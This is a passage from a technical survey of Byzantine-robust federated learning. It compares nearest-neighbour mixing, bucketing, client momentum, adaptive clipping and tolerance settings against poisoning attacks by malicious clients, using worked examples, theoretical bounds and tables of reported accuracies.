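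In the eleven-client example with f = 2, each update is averaged with its eight closest neighbours. For a +1, these are the other five +1s and three −1s, so the average is (6 − 3)/9, or 0.33. For a −1, they are the other four −1s and four +1s, so the average is (4 − 5)/9, or −0.11. The median of the eleven averages is 0.33, compared with 1 without mixing. This is further from the true average of 0.09 than bucketing usually gets in this example, but the result is the same in every round. Mixing also shrinks the gap between the two groups from 2 to 0.44, which cuts the variance by a factor of 20.

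Attackers can enter a neighbourhood, but they can do only limited damage there. A neighbourhood and the set of honest clients both have n − f members, so they differ in at most f members. An attacker that displaces an honest update must be at least as close to the centre of the neighbourhood as that update. Allouah and colleagues used these two facts to prove that the variance of the mixed honest updates, plus the squared shift in their average, is at most 8f/(n − f) times the original variance.

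### Robustness coefficients before and after mixing

Mixing matters most for rules whose robustness coefficient κ (the worst-case squared error relative to the honest variance) does not shrink as attackers become rarer. Suppose 1,000 honest clients are evenly split between +1 and −1, and a single attacker sends +1. The median, Krum and the geometric median all return 1. The honest average is 0 and the honest variance is 1, so κ is at least 1 for all three, even though only about one client in a thousand is Byzantine. NNM changes the +1s to 0.002 and the −1s to 0, so the median becomes 0.002.

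No rule's κ can fall below f/(n − 2f), by the earlier argument about two indistinguishable worlds. Suppose n − f clients send 0 and f clients send 1. The rule has to return 0, in case everyone who sent 0 is honest. But if the f clients that sent 1 are honest and f of the others are Byzantine, the honest average is f/(n − f) and the honest variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the squared error by the variance gives f/(n − 2f), which is about 0.001 with 1,001 clients and one attacker.

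Allouah and colleagues showed that applying NNM before a rule with coefficient κ gives a combined coefficient of at most

κ′ = 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f)

If a rule's κ is constant, κ′ shrinks in proportion to the Byzantine share, as the floor does. The table gives the coefficients they proved for four rules, including a version of Krum that counts n − f neighbours. It also gives the coefficient Gaucher and colleagues proved for their self-adjusting form of centred clipping. In the formulas, r = f/(n − 2f).

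| Rule | Proven κ | n = 17, f = 4 | The same with NNM | n = 100, f = 5 | The same with NNM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 8.7 | 23.8 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 8.3 | 23.0 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 8.3 | 23.0 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 3.9 | 11.9 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Self-adjusting clipping | 2f/(n − 3f) | 1.6 | 6.4 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
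| Floor for any rule | r | 0.44 | | 0.056 | |

With 100 clients and five attackers, NNM halves the proven coefficient of Krum and both medians. With 17 clients and four attackers, as in Allouah and colleagues' main experiment, the factor 8f/(n − f) is about 2.5, and the bound gets worse for every rule. In general, the bound improves only if f/n is below κ/(8 + 9κ) (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026, *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*). This threshold is always less than 1/9, so with 17 clients the bound can improve only if there is at most one attacker.

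Mixing can help even when the bound is weak, because the constants in the proof are loose. Suppose that, of 13 honest clients, seven send +1 and six send −1, and four attackers send +1. The median is 1, while the honest average is 0.08. NNM changes each +1 to 0.69 and each −1 to 0.08, so the median becomes 0.69. The squared error falls from 0.85 to 0.38, although the lemma does not guarantee any improvement in this case.

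The bounds for the trimmed mean are loose as well. The direct calculation given earlier shows that its κ equals the floor, so mixing cannot improve it in the worst case. In the eleven-client example, a trimmed mean that drops two values from each end returns 1/7 with or without NNM. Worst-case theory therefore does not support, for the trimmed mean, the claim in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) that bucketing or NNM is necessary when clients' data differ. Mixing could still help on the inputs that arise in actual training.

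Mixing also changes the guarantee for the trained model. With full gradients and an aggregation rule whose κ is bounded by a constant, NNM guarantees a squared gradient norm of order (f/n) · G² in every run, while bucketing guarantees the same order only on average over the random shuffles.

### Five attacks on seventeen clients

In practice, NNM had a large advantage. Allouah and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and a very uneven Dirichlet split (α = 0.1). They tested five attacks: ALIE, inner-product manipulation, label flipping, sign flipping and mimic. In the first two, the attackers searched each round for the strength that pushed the server's aggregate furthest from the honest average. The table shows each method's accuracy under the attack that hurt it most.

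| Rule | Alone | With bucketing (s = 2) | With NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Training without attackers reached 98.0%, so even the best defence was 19 percentage points lower. These are the highest accuracies reached in 800 steps, averaged over five runs, and reporting the peak makes all of the methods look better. The median and the trimmed mean have the same score with bucketing because they become the same rule. Four of the nine groups may be contaminated, so the trimmed mean drops four values from each end and keeps only the middle one, which is the median.

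The trimmed mean gained more than 50 points from NNM, although its κ cannot improve. Allouah and colleagues suggest that average-case analysis could explain such gains. Others have since combined NNM with the trimmed mean. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), for instance, uses both to defend clients that exchange models without a server.

The geometric median did better without NNM under some attacks. Under ALIE, it reached 92.0% on its own and 81.3% with NNM. Under sign flipping, it reached 91.3% with bucketing and 86.3% with NNM. If the attack were known in advance, leaving out NNM could sometimes give better results, but the geometric median alone and the geometric median with bucketing each fell below 60% under at least one other attack.

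Bucketing also did well against mimic, the attack it was designed to counter. All four rules reached between 94% and 98% with bucketing, including Krum, which had reached only 53% in the earlier experiment. The improvement may not come from bucketing itself, because the two experiments split the data differently and clients in the later one sent running averages of their gradients. Bucketing's low worst-case scores come from ALIE and inner-product manipulation.

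### Why random groups are unreliable

A shuffle can fail to reduce the differences between clients' updates. In the eleven-client example, about 2% of shuffles pair every +1 with another +1 and every −1 with another −1, leaving one −1 on its own. The group averages are then three +1s and three −1s, as far apart as the original updates. Allouah and colleagues point out that any shuffle, with any group size, fails to bring some sets of honest updates closer together. Training lasts for hundreds of rounds, and attackers can do most of their damage in the rounds where the shuffle fails.

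The shuffle also determines how many groups contain attackers. With 17 clients, four of them attackers, and groups of two, the attackers all land in separate groups in about 66% of rounds. They then contaminate four of the nine group averages, one short of a majority. Each attacker can move its group's average by any amount, because its partner's update makes up only half of that average.

Allouah and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 17 clients, two of them Byzantine, and a moderately uneven data split (α = 1). During training, they measured the distance between the server's aggregate and the average of the honest updates, relative to the standard deviation of those updates. This error fluctuated with bucketing and stayed lower with NNM. In the same setting, bucketing with either the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median ended near 10% accuracy under ALIE, no better than guessing.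 With bucketing on a much more even split (α = 10), the coordinate-wise median stayed at 10% and the geometric median barely reached 30%.

However, the CIFAR-10 comparison may be unfair to bucketing. The researchers always used the largest group size that the theory permits, which is four for two attackers among 17 clients. Two of the resulting five groups may be contaminated, so a Byzantine share of 12% can become 40%. With groups of two, which Karimireddy and colleagues recommend based on their experiments, at most two of nine groups would have been contaminated. The MNIST comparison does not have this problem, because with four attackers the theory permits groups of at most two.

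Bucketing can also do harm when clients' data are identically distributed. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, tests this case on CIFAR-10 with attackers who poison their training data. Averaged over the attacks, bucketing reached 47.5% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for the plain average and 75.1% for the median. Here the server gains little from lower variance between clients, but mixing still risks contaminating more of its inputs.

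### What mixing costs

Bucketing adds almost no computation, since the server only has to average each update into one group. It can save time because the robust aggregation rule then has fewer inputs to process.

NNM computes the distance between every pair of clients' updates, so its computation time grows with the square of the number of clients. There are 136 pairs with 17 clients and 499,500 with 1,000, and each distance calculation covers every model parameter. The coordinate-wise median's computation time grows only in proportion to the number of clients, so when the two are used together in a large federation, NNM can take most of the time. Krum already compares every pair, and NNM adds computation of the same order. Allouah and colleagues suggest using approximate neighbour searches to reduce the computation.

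Bucketing also requires less information about clients' updates than NNM does. The server needs only the sum of each group's updates, which it could obtain through secure aggregation without access to individual updates. NNM requires the distances between individual clients' updates. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) has the clients and server compute the neighbourhoods jointly, aiming to keep each client's data private even if a limited number of clients collude.

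Gaucher and colleagues describe NNM as one simulated round of gossip, a procedure in which participants repeatedly average their values with their peers'. They show that a generalised version of NNM can mix the updates more tightly. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) adapts the analysis of NNM to a definition of robustness that uses plain distances instead of squared ones.

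### Attackers among the neighbours

NNM works best against attackers that are far from everyone else. Suppose five honest clients send +1, four send −1, and two attackers send 100. Each honest client's nine nearest updates are the nine honest ones, so NNM replaces every honest update with the honest average, 0.11. The median of the mixed updates is therefore also 0.11.

Suppose the attackers send 2.9 instead. They are then 1.9 away from the +1s, while the −1s are 2 away. Each +1 therefore counts both attackers among its neighbours and leaves out two of the honest −1s, so its average is 0.98. Each −1 still has an average of 0.11, but the −1s are in the minority, so the median is 0.98. Without mixing it would have been 1, so NNM barely helps. The attack works because the attackers are closer to one group of honest clients than the other honest group is, and getting that close is easier when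 the honest groups are further apart.

Wang and colleagues observed the same pattern on MNIST with 20 clients. They sorted a fraction ρ of the training data by digit before dividing it among the clients, and distributed the rest at random. The attackers used inner-product manipulation with vectors several times as long as the average honest gradient. At ρ = 0.5, rules with NNM stayed accurate with up to nine attackers, while the same rules without it deteriorated beyond six. With six attackers, NNM helped most rules up to ρ = 0.6, but they failed above 0.8. The researchers attribute the failures to neighbourhoods that increasingly include attackers.

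In the same tests, rules with bucketing failed once there were more than four attackers. Groups of two would explain this threshold, because five attackers among 20 clients can contaminate half of the ten groups. With six or more attackers, the formula for choosing s would have ruled out grouping, so those failures show what happens when a server keeps mixing updates even though there are too many attackers for the group size.

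Wang and colleagues propose a rule that, instead of mixing updates, ignores any update outside a radius that the server estimates from the data. Under this attack, it was more accurate than the other rules with either form of mixing, for every number of attackers. However, they compared it with mixing only under this attack, which favors a rule that discards distant updates because the malicious vectors are very long. The result does not show how the rule compares with NNM under ALIE or mimic.

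Attackers can also exploit skew in the honest gradients, where most lie to one side of their average. *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* (2025) describes such an attack and includes bucketing and NNM among the defences it considers. The example with attackers at 2.9 shows why skew could be a problem for NNM. The attackers only need to send updates close to those of the larger group of honest clients to move the median towards their own.

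Honest clients can also help keep attackers out of the neighbourhoods by making their updates more alike before sending them to the server. In *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025), they do this by reweighting their own losses. The experiments compared NNM with and without reweighting at four levels of heterogeneity. At the three milder levels, NNM alone kept worst-case accuracy above 91%, and reweighting added less than one percentage point. At the most extreme level, accuracy with NNM alone fell to 61.0% under sign flipping, with a standard deviation of 35 points between runs, which suggests that training collapsed in some runs and succeeded in others. With reweighting, worst-case accuracy at that level was 90.9%.

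## What can momentum and clipping remove, and what remains?

Momentum can remove almost all the error caused by small batches, and clipping can limit the damage from very large malicious updates. Neither removes the error caused by lasting differences between clients' data. Clients apply momentum before they send their updates, and the server does the clipping.

### How momentum averages out batch noise

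With client momentum, each client sends a running average m_i of its own gradients in place of the latest gradient g_i:

new m_i = β · old m_i + (1 − β) · g_i

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weight of old gradients decreases. With β = 0.9, the latest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09 and the one before that 0.081. Karimireddy and colleagues describe this as averaging over about 1/(1 − β) gradients, here ten. If the model barely changes while these gradients are computed, the averaging multiplies the variance of the noise by (1 − β)/(1 + β), or 1/19 for β = 0.9.

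The two honest clients in the earlier example have full gradients of 1 and 5, and σ² = 4. Their average gradient is 3, and each full gradient is 2 away from it.

| β | Variance from batch noise | Variance from different data | Mean squared distance of an update from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 4 | 4.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 4 | 4.02 |

Raising β brings the total closer to 4 but never below it. A bound by Toso and colleagues has the same form. Momentum multiplies its noise term by (1 − β)/(1 + β), but the term for differences between clients does not have this factor.

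Clients have to do this averaging before the server aggregates. Suppose clients hold identical data, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and ALIE attackers can hide a shift of 0.5, a quarter of that. If the server averages its own results over many rounds, the noise cancels but the shift stays at 0.5, because the attackers push in the same direction every time. If the clients average first with β = 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 0.46 and the hidden shift to about 0.11.

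### The error floor with and without momentum

Ruan and colleagues analysed robust training with small batches for any aggregation rule with robustness coefficient κ. However long training runs, their bound on the average squared gradient norm does not fall below the order of

κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²) without momentum, and

κG²/(1 − κB²) with momentum.

In both cases, the rest of the error shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds, so momentum lowers the floor but does not improve this rate. The rate improves to 1/T under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient norm to be at least 2μ times the excess loss. The floors for the excess loss are then the two expressions above divided by μ.

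The σ² term disappears only if β approaches 1 as training gets longer; a fixed β of 0.9 would leave some of it in place. A high β gives more weight to old gradients, which were computed on earlier models, so it works only with a small learning rate. The two are therefore linked by setting β = 1 − 32γL, where γ is the learning rate and L bounds the curvature of the honest average loss.

The guarantee with momentum also needs a stricter condition. Without momentum, κB² must be below 1 if the learning rate is small. With momentum, the detailed proof requires κB² < 1/56, though the researchers say different parameters could relax this to 1/28. With ten clients and one attacker, the smallest possible κ is 1/8, so the 1/56 condition lowers the limit on B² from 8 to 1/7. The gap may come from the proof technique, but for now theory supports momentum only for clients whose gradients differ little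 in scale.

### Two honest clients and a bad rule

Ruan and colleagues also proved lower bounds, using two honest clients and no attackers. The harm comes from the aggregation rule, which makes the largest error its κ allows, always in the same harmful direction.

Suppose κ = 1/4, G² = 3 and B² = 1. Client 1 has the gradient 1.5θ + 1.5 and prefers θ = −1. Client 2 has the gradient 0.5θ − 1.5 and prefers θ = 3. Their average gradient is θ, so the best shared model is θ = 0. Each client's gradient differs from the average by 0.5θ + 1.5, in opposite directions. The rule may be off by √κ = 1/2 of that distance, so it returns

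θ − (0.5θ + 1.5)/2 = 0.75θ − 0.75

This is zero at θ = 1, where training stops. The squared average gradient there is 1, which equals κG²/(1 − κB²) = 0.75/0.75.

Momentum changes nothing at θ = 1. The clients' gradients there are 3 and −1, and a running average of a constant is the same constant. The rule's inputs therefore still have an average of 1 and a spread of 2, and it returns 1 − 2/2 = 0.

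The published proof does not fully establish the factor 1/(1 − κB²), because with the proof's parameters the error stays finite as κB² approaches 1. The parameters in this example establish the factor for any κB² below 1.

Batch noise can cause a similar drift even if both clients have the same loss, θ²/2. Suppose each client's gradient is too high or too low by σ = 2, with equal probability. In half the rounds the two errors agree, so the updates are identical and the rule must return them unchanged. In the other half the errors cancel in the average, but each update lies 2 away from it, so the rule may subtract 1. The average shift is 0.5, and training settles around θ = 0.5. With β = 0.9 and a small learning rate, the two clients' running averages are much closer together, which limits the shift to about 0.16.

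These lower bounds are narrower than the two-world argument, which covers every algorithm. They show that nobody can prove a lower error floor from κ alone, but a particular rule may still achieve one.

### What happened in experiments

Ruan and colleagues separated the two sources of error by varying the batch size and the data split. They trained a small network on MNIST with 17 clients, using Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. The baseline was plain averaging over the honest clients, with momentum.

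- With batches of 64 and a very uneven Dirichlet split (α = 0.1), momentum made almost no difference, and every rule fell short of the baseline although nobody attacked.
- With batches of a single example and a fairly even split (α = 10), again without attackers, training without momentum did much worse than the baseline. Training with momentum came close to it.
- With single-example batches and the very uneven split, momentum helped in every test but never closed the gap. The tests covered training without an attack and with four Byzantine clients that used label flipping, sign flipping or ALIE.

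A larger network on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern at α = 0.5. That comparison slightly favours momentum because the researchers reported the best result from five values of β.

Other forms of momentum leave the same error. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) studies Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises the momentum of a network's weight matrices. The error bound for this method includes a heterogeneity term that no choice of learning rate or momentum parameter removes. Islamov and colleagues use momentum to smooth the noise that clients add for privacy, and their bound also has a term for Byzantine clients.

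### How many gradients robust training needs

Removing the noise takes computation, and Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, worked out the minimum. They split the final gradient norm into a permanent part, of order √κ · G in the worst case, and a part ε that more computation can reduce. One query means that every honest client computes one stochastic gradient. For strongly convex losses, the number of queries must be at least of the order

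κσ²/ε² + σ²/((n − f)ε²) + √(L/μ) · log(μR/ε)

where R is the distance from the starting model to the best one. The last term is the cost of ordinary optimisation without noise. The middle term is the cost of averaging out noise when the server knows who is honest, and it falls as more honest clients join. The κσ²/ε² term is the extra cost of a robust rule. It does not fall, because the rule's error depends on how much individual updates vary, not on how many there are.

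With σ² = 4, ε = 0.1, ten clients and two attackers, the κσ²/ε² term is at least 133 and the middle term is 50, ignoring constants. With 1,000 clients and 200 attackers, the middle term drops to 0.5, but the κσ²/ε² term is still about 133. A large federation thus loses most of the usual benefit of averaging over many clients. This lower bound, like those of Ruan and colleagues, assumes the worst aggregation rule with a given κ.

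Shi and colleagues also designed methods that combine larger batches with Nesterov acceleration, which speeds up gradient descent. They could not rely on momentum to remove the noise, because that requires β close to 1 and acceleration needs a lower value. Their guarantee for strongly convex losses contains extra factors of √(L/μ) in the permanent error and (L/μ)^1.5 in the noise terms, although they describe the method as exactly optimal. If L/μ is 100, those factors are 10 and 1,000. The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate as ε shrinks, but at different rates as L/μ increases.

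Variance reduction, which Gorbunov and colleagues applied to training with Byzantine clients in 2023, also removes noise. Each client occasionally computes its full gradient. In other rounds it computes the gradient of a small batch at both the new and the old model, and adds the difference to its previous estimate. If each example's loss is (θ − a)²/2, with a different a for each example, the difference is the same whichever examples the client draws, so the noise cancels. The client then sends its exact full gradient, which may still be far from the other clients' gradients.

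### Choosing a radius for centred clipping

Centred clipping matched plain averaging on uneven data in the earlier MNIST test because a large enough radius τ leaves every honest update unchanged. Karimireddy and colleagues explain the good result by citing a proof that centred clipping is robust without bucketing. That proof only covers cases where up to 10% of clients are Byzantine, but centred clipping also did well with 20% in their mimic experiment.

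A suitable clipping radius depends on how much the honest updates differ. Suppose the reference point is 0, six honest clients send 0, two other honest clients send 4, and two attackers may send anything. Without clipping, the honest clients contribute 8/10 = 0.8 to the result.

| Radius τ | Contribution of the honest clients | Largest shift the attackers can cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
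| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 20 |

A clipping radius of 1 removes three quarters of the unusual clients' influence, while a radius of 100 leaves their updates intact but lets the attackers dominate. Even the best radius here lets the attackers send updates as large as those the two unusual clients need to send.

The honest spread also changes during training, and momentum reduces it. Karimireddy and colleagues used a clipping radius of τ = 10/(1 − β) against all attacks without tuning it for each one. They left open how to set the radius automatically, which Gaucher and colleagues' self-adjusting version addresses.

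### Clipping that adapts to each round

A simpler form of clipping shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C before the server applies a robust rule. Earlier experiments often used it, with mixed results. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) tested C = 2 on MNIST with ten honest clients, three attackers and extremely uneven data. This threshold worked against sign flipping but failed completely against label flipping.

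They also proved that clipping gradients at a fixed threshold C leaves a robust rule with no finite κ. Suppose all honest clients send the same gradient, of length 10. The variance of these gradients is zero, so a robust rule must return that gradient exactly. With C = 2, clipping shortens each gradient to length 2, and the server returns a gradient of length 2 instead.

Their alternative, Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC), sets the length anew in each round:

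1. The server sorts the n gradients by length.
2. It computes k = 2(f/n)(n − f), rounded down.
3. It shortens the k longest gradients to the length of the next longest.
4. It applies a robust rule to the result.

With ten clients and two attackers, k is 3, so the server shortens the three longest gradients to the length of the fourth. Since k is never less than f, at least one of the k + 1 longest gradients is honest, so no attacker's gradient remains longer than the longest honest one.

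ARC raises a rule's coefficient from κ to at most κ + 2f/(n − 2f), which is never more than 3κ, so the proven worst-case error bound gets larger. The researchers explain ARC's practical success with a different theorem, which shows that training with ARC can have a smaller error than the general lower bound if honest gradients are small at the starting model. This assumption excludes the cases that give rise to the breakdown point 1/(2 + B²), in which the possible best models lie arbitrarily far from the start.

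The theorem applies only when the Byzantine share is extremely close to the breakdown point. For B² = 2, its constants require a share within about 0.07% of 1/4 in relative terms, which is possible only with more than 1,440 clients. The general lower bound is very large there, so an error below it need not be small. The theorem also relies on a lemma that the server's aggregate is never longer than the longest honest gradient, but some robust rules violate this. For example, the vectors (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) each have length about 1.41, but their coordinate-wise median is (1, 1, 1), which has length about 1.73. The definition of κ still limits the aggregate to a constant multiple of the longest honest gradient, so the general argument may still work with different constants.

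The practical gains were large even with a single attacker. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 17 clients, one of them Byzantine, under the most harmful of five attacks. All methods also used nearest-neighbour mixing.

| Rule | α = 0.2, no clipping | α = 0.2, ARC | α = 0.075, no clipping | α = 0.075, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |
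| Coordinate-wise median | 43.4% | 69.4% | 13.7% | 62.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 59.9% |
| Averaging, no attackers | 76.5% | | 70% | |

ARC closed much of the accuracy gap to attack-free training, but 7 to 10 percentage points remained. These figures use peak accuracy during training, which makes every method look better. On MNIST with ten honest clients and one attacker, ARC made little difference on splits of α = 0.5 or milder. On extremely uneven data, it raised worst-case accuracy from about 15% to more than 85%.

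The starting model also mattered, as the theorem suggests. When Allouah and colleagues multiplied the standard initial parameters by four, ARC's advantage shrank, and at a factor of five it disappeared. Ordinary training without attackers also failed at a factor of five, so ARC is not the only method that needs a good starting model.

ARC does not remove the error floor in the ten-client example with equal curvature, because shortening the two unusual clients' gradients is right if those clients are Byzantine but wrong if they are honest.

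### Shifts hidden in a few parameters

Clipping by length misses a gradient of normal length that is badly wrong in a few parameters. Gradient splitting, which Liu, Chen and colleagues tested against ALIE, targets this weakness by checking random groups of parameters separately. By the earlier calculation, an attacker can move a single parameter by about 1,600 standard deviations and still look normal across all 2.5 million. With groups of 2,500 parameters, the limit falls to about √2,500 = 50 standard deviations. Splitting does not limit an attacker that copies an honest client in this way, because the copy looks honest in every group.

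### Several local steps and a sample of clients

Momentum suits clients that take part in every round. A phone that the server selects once in a hundred rounds would send an average of gradients computed on long-outdated models. Federated systems usually have each selected client take several steps on its own data instead, which also averages out noise.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, analysed this procedure. In each round the server picks m clients at random, and each honest one takes K local steps and sends the total change in its model. If the robust rule allows for q Byzantine clients among the m, the lasting error is of the order

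(q/m) · (σ²/K + G²)

With q/m = 0.2, σ² = 4 and G² = 3, this is 1.4 for one local step, 0.68 for ten and 0.61 for a hundred. It never falls below 0.6, the part due to heterogeneity. An earlier analysis by Data and Diggavi suggested that more local steps increase the error. The newer result depends on small local steps, which keep the clients' models from drifting far apart within a round.

Sampling clients adds another risk, because a small sample can contain a much higher proportion of attackers than the full population. If 10% of clients are Byzantine and the server picks one per round, the chance of never picking an attacker in 100 rounds is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. If the server instead picks ten clients per round from a large population with the same share of attackers, half or more are Byzantine in only about 0.16% of rounds. But the chance of at least one such round in 1,000 is about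 80%, and no robust rule is guaranteed to work in that round.

Allouah and colleagues give a sample size that avoids this. All T rounds stay within the limit q with probability at least p if q/m lies between f/n and one half and

m ≥ ln(T/(1 − p)) / D

where D = a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), with a = q/m and b = f/n. D measures how unlikely it is that a sample with a Byzantine share of a comes from a population with a share of b. The table applies the condition to 1,000 clients, 100 of them Byzantine, over 1,000 rounds with p = 99%.

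| Clients per round (m) | Byzantine clients to allow for (q) | Smallest possible κ |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16 | 2 |
| 260 | 52 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 (everyone) | 100 | 0.125 |

A typical sample of 40 clients contains only four attackers, but the rule must tolerate 16 in case of an unlucky draw. This makes its smallest possible κ 16 times as large as when every client takes part. Larger samples reduce the lasting error, but beyond a certain size each additional client helps less.

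## What does a defence cost when it expects too many or too few attackers?

A server that defends against Byzantine clients can err by discarding an honest client or by admitting a Byzantine one. Suppose nine honest clients report 0 and a tenth client reports 10. The plain average is 1, while a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end is 0. If the tenth client is honest, 1 is correct and the trimmed mean has discarded real data. If it is Byzantine, 0 is correct and the average has included an attacker's value. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it cannot tell from them which error it is making.

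The two errors are equally large here only because the tenth client sent 10. An attacker could send 10,000 and move the average to 1,000, whereas the error from discarding an honest client is limited by how much its data differ from the others'. Expecting too many attackers therefore seems safer than expecting too few, although it reduces accuracy even when nobody attacks.

Most robust rules have a tolerance, f̂, which sets how many Byzantine clients they should withstand. It is the operator's guess at the true number, f. The trimmed mean drops f̂ values from each end, and nearest-neighbour mixing averages n − f̂ updates. The coordinate-wise median has no such setting, but it is a trimmed mean with the largest possible tolerance, so choosing it also amounts to a guess. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyses what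 happens when the guess is wrong.

### A tolerance that is too low

If the assumed number of attackers, f̂, is below the true number, f, a rule may have no finite robustness coefficient κ. Chen and colleagues prove this with the trimmed mean. Suppose seven honest clients send 0, three attackers send 1, and the server drops two values from each end. The remaining six values include one attacker's 1, so their mean is 1/6. The honest updates are identical, so their variance is zero and the permitted error is zero for any κ. If the attackers send a million instead of 1, the result is about 167,000.

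Training can then diverge even without heterogeneity, when every honest client has the same loss, θ²/2. In the proof, the attackers send larger values each round and drive the model further from the optimum. The median avoids this failure because it withstands any minority of attackers, however many the operator expects.

### A tolerance that is too high

If f̂ is at least f, the rule remains robust, but its κ for the clients who are really honest cannot be below

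f̂/(n − f − f̂)

The proof adapts the earlier argument for the limit f/(n − 2f). If f̂ clients send 1 and the rest send 0, a rule with tolerance f̂ must return 0, even if the f Byzantine clients are among those sending 0 and the honest average is f̂/(n − f). With ten clients, a tolerance of one and no attackers, the limit is 1/9.

Chen and colleagues show that Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing has a κ of at most 84 times this limit. The trimmed mean's κ equals this limit. The calculation is the same as before, except that the averages are over n − f − f̂ honest values instead of n − 2f. The table gives the limit for 100 clients.

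| Tolerance f̂ | Smallest possible κ, no attackers | Smallest possible κ, ten attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no finite κ |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 1.20 |

The limit depends mainly on how many attackers the server allows for. A server that allows for 20 has nearly the same limit when nobody attacks as when ten clients do. The same applies to a server that samples 40 clients per round and allows for 16 attackers in case of an unlucky draw. In a typical round, with four attackers, its limit is 16/20 = 0.8, compared with 4/32 = 0.125 if it allowed for only four.

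The limit also applies to training. For any rule with tolerance f̂, Chen and colleagues construct clients for which the squared norm of the honest clients' average gradient stays at or above f̂G²/(n − f − f̂) in the long run, unless the model never moves from its starting point. In their construction, the loss is lowest at θ = −1 for f̂ clients and at 0 for all the others. The rule ignores the f̂ clients, so training settles at 0, although the best model is −f̂/(n − f). The Byzantine clients follow the training procedure throughout, so the defence causes all of the error.

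This analysis assumes that G² alone bounds the honest variance. When B² is positive, too high a tolerance can stop learning altogether. Suppose ten honest clients train one parameter, but only two of them have data that bear on it. Those two have the loss (θ − 4)²/2 and the other eight have a flat loss. A trimmed mean with a tolerance of two drops both non-zero gradients in every round, so the parameter never moves. These clients satisfy the heterogeneity condition with G² = 0 and B² = 4. Gradient descent has a guarantee only if κB² is below 1, which, with the smallest possible κ and no attackers, means

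f̂/n < 1/(1 + B²)

Here the right side is 1/5, exactly the share that the server allows for.

### Accuracy lost when nobody attacks

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, study accuracy when no clients are faulty or malicious (f = 0), which they call no-attack accuracy. They measure a rule's error against the plain average of all clients and prove that the worst-case error grows with the number of Byzantine clients the rule can tolerate.

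The smallest possible worst-case ratio of squared error to the variance of the updates is f̂/(n − f̂), which the trimmed mean attains. For the median of eleven clients, the worst-case ratio is 5/6. The earlier example with six clients at +1 and five at −1 reaches it, since the median's squared error is (10/11)², or about 0.83, and the variance is about 0.99. For the geometric median, the worst-case ratio is 1. When honest clients hold identical data and send full gradients, the variance is zero and the defence adds no error. The error floor in training is the product of f̂/(n − f̂) and G².

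Yang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 without any attackers and raised the tolerance from zero to seven. On a very uneven Dirichlet split (α = 0.1), accuracy fell from about 89% to about 40% with Multi-Krum and to 10%, no better than guessing, with the trimmed mean. Nearest-neighbour mixing brought the trimmed mean's accuracy back up to about 86% when the mixing step allowed for only one attacker. This step replaces each update with the average of all but one of the updates, so it is close to plain averaging and gives little protection against seven attackers.

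Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean when it was set for too many attackers and when it was set for too few. They trained a ResNet-20 network on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, and the Byzantine clients sent random noise. The table shows test accuracy.

| Tolerance f̂ | No attackers, α = 0.1 | No attackers, α = 10 | Four attackers, α = 0.1 | Four attackers, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
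| 2 | 53.0% | 79.6% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 77.7% | 49.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Without attackers, the highest tolerance lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points on the fairly even split and 22 on the very uneven one. Guessing one attacker too few is far worse than guessing one too many, even though noise is a crude attack. If the noise is much larger than the honest values, each attacker's value is equally likely to land at the top or the bottom of the sorted list. With four attackers and a tolerance of three, the defence keeps one of their values only when all four land at the same end. This happens for one parameter in eight, which was enough to ruin training.

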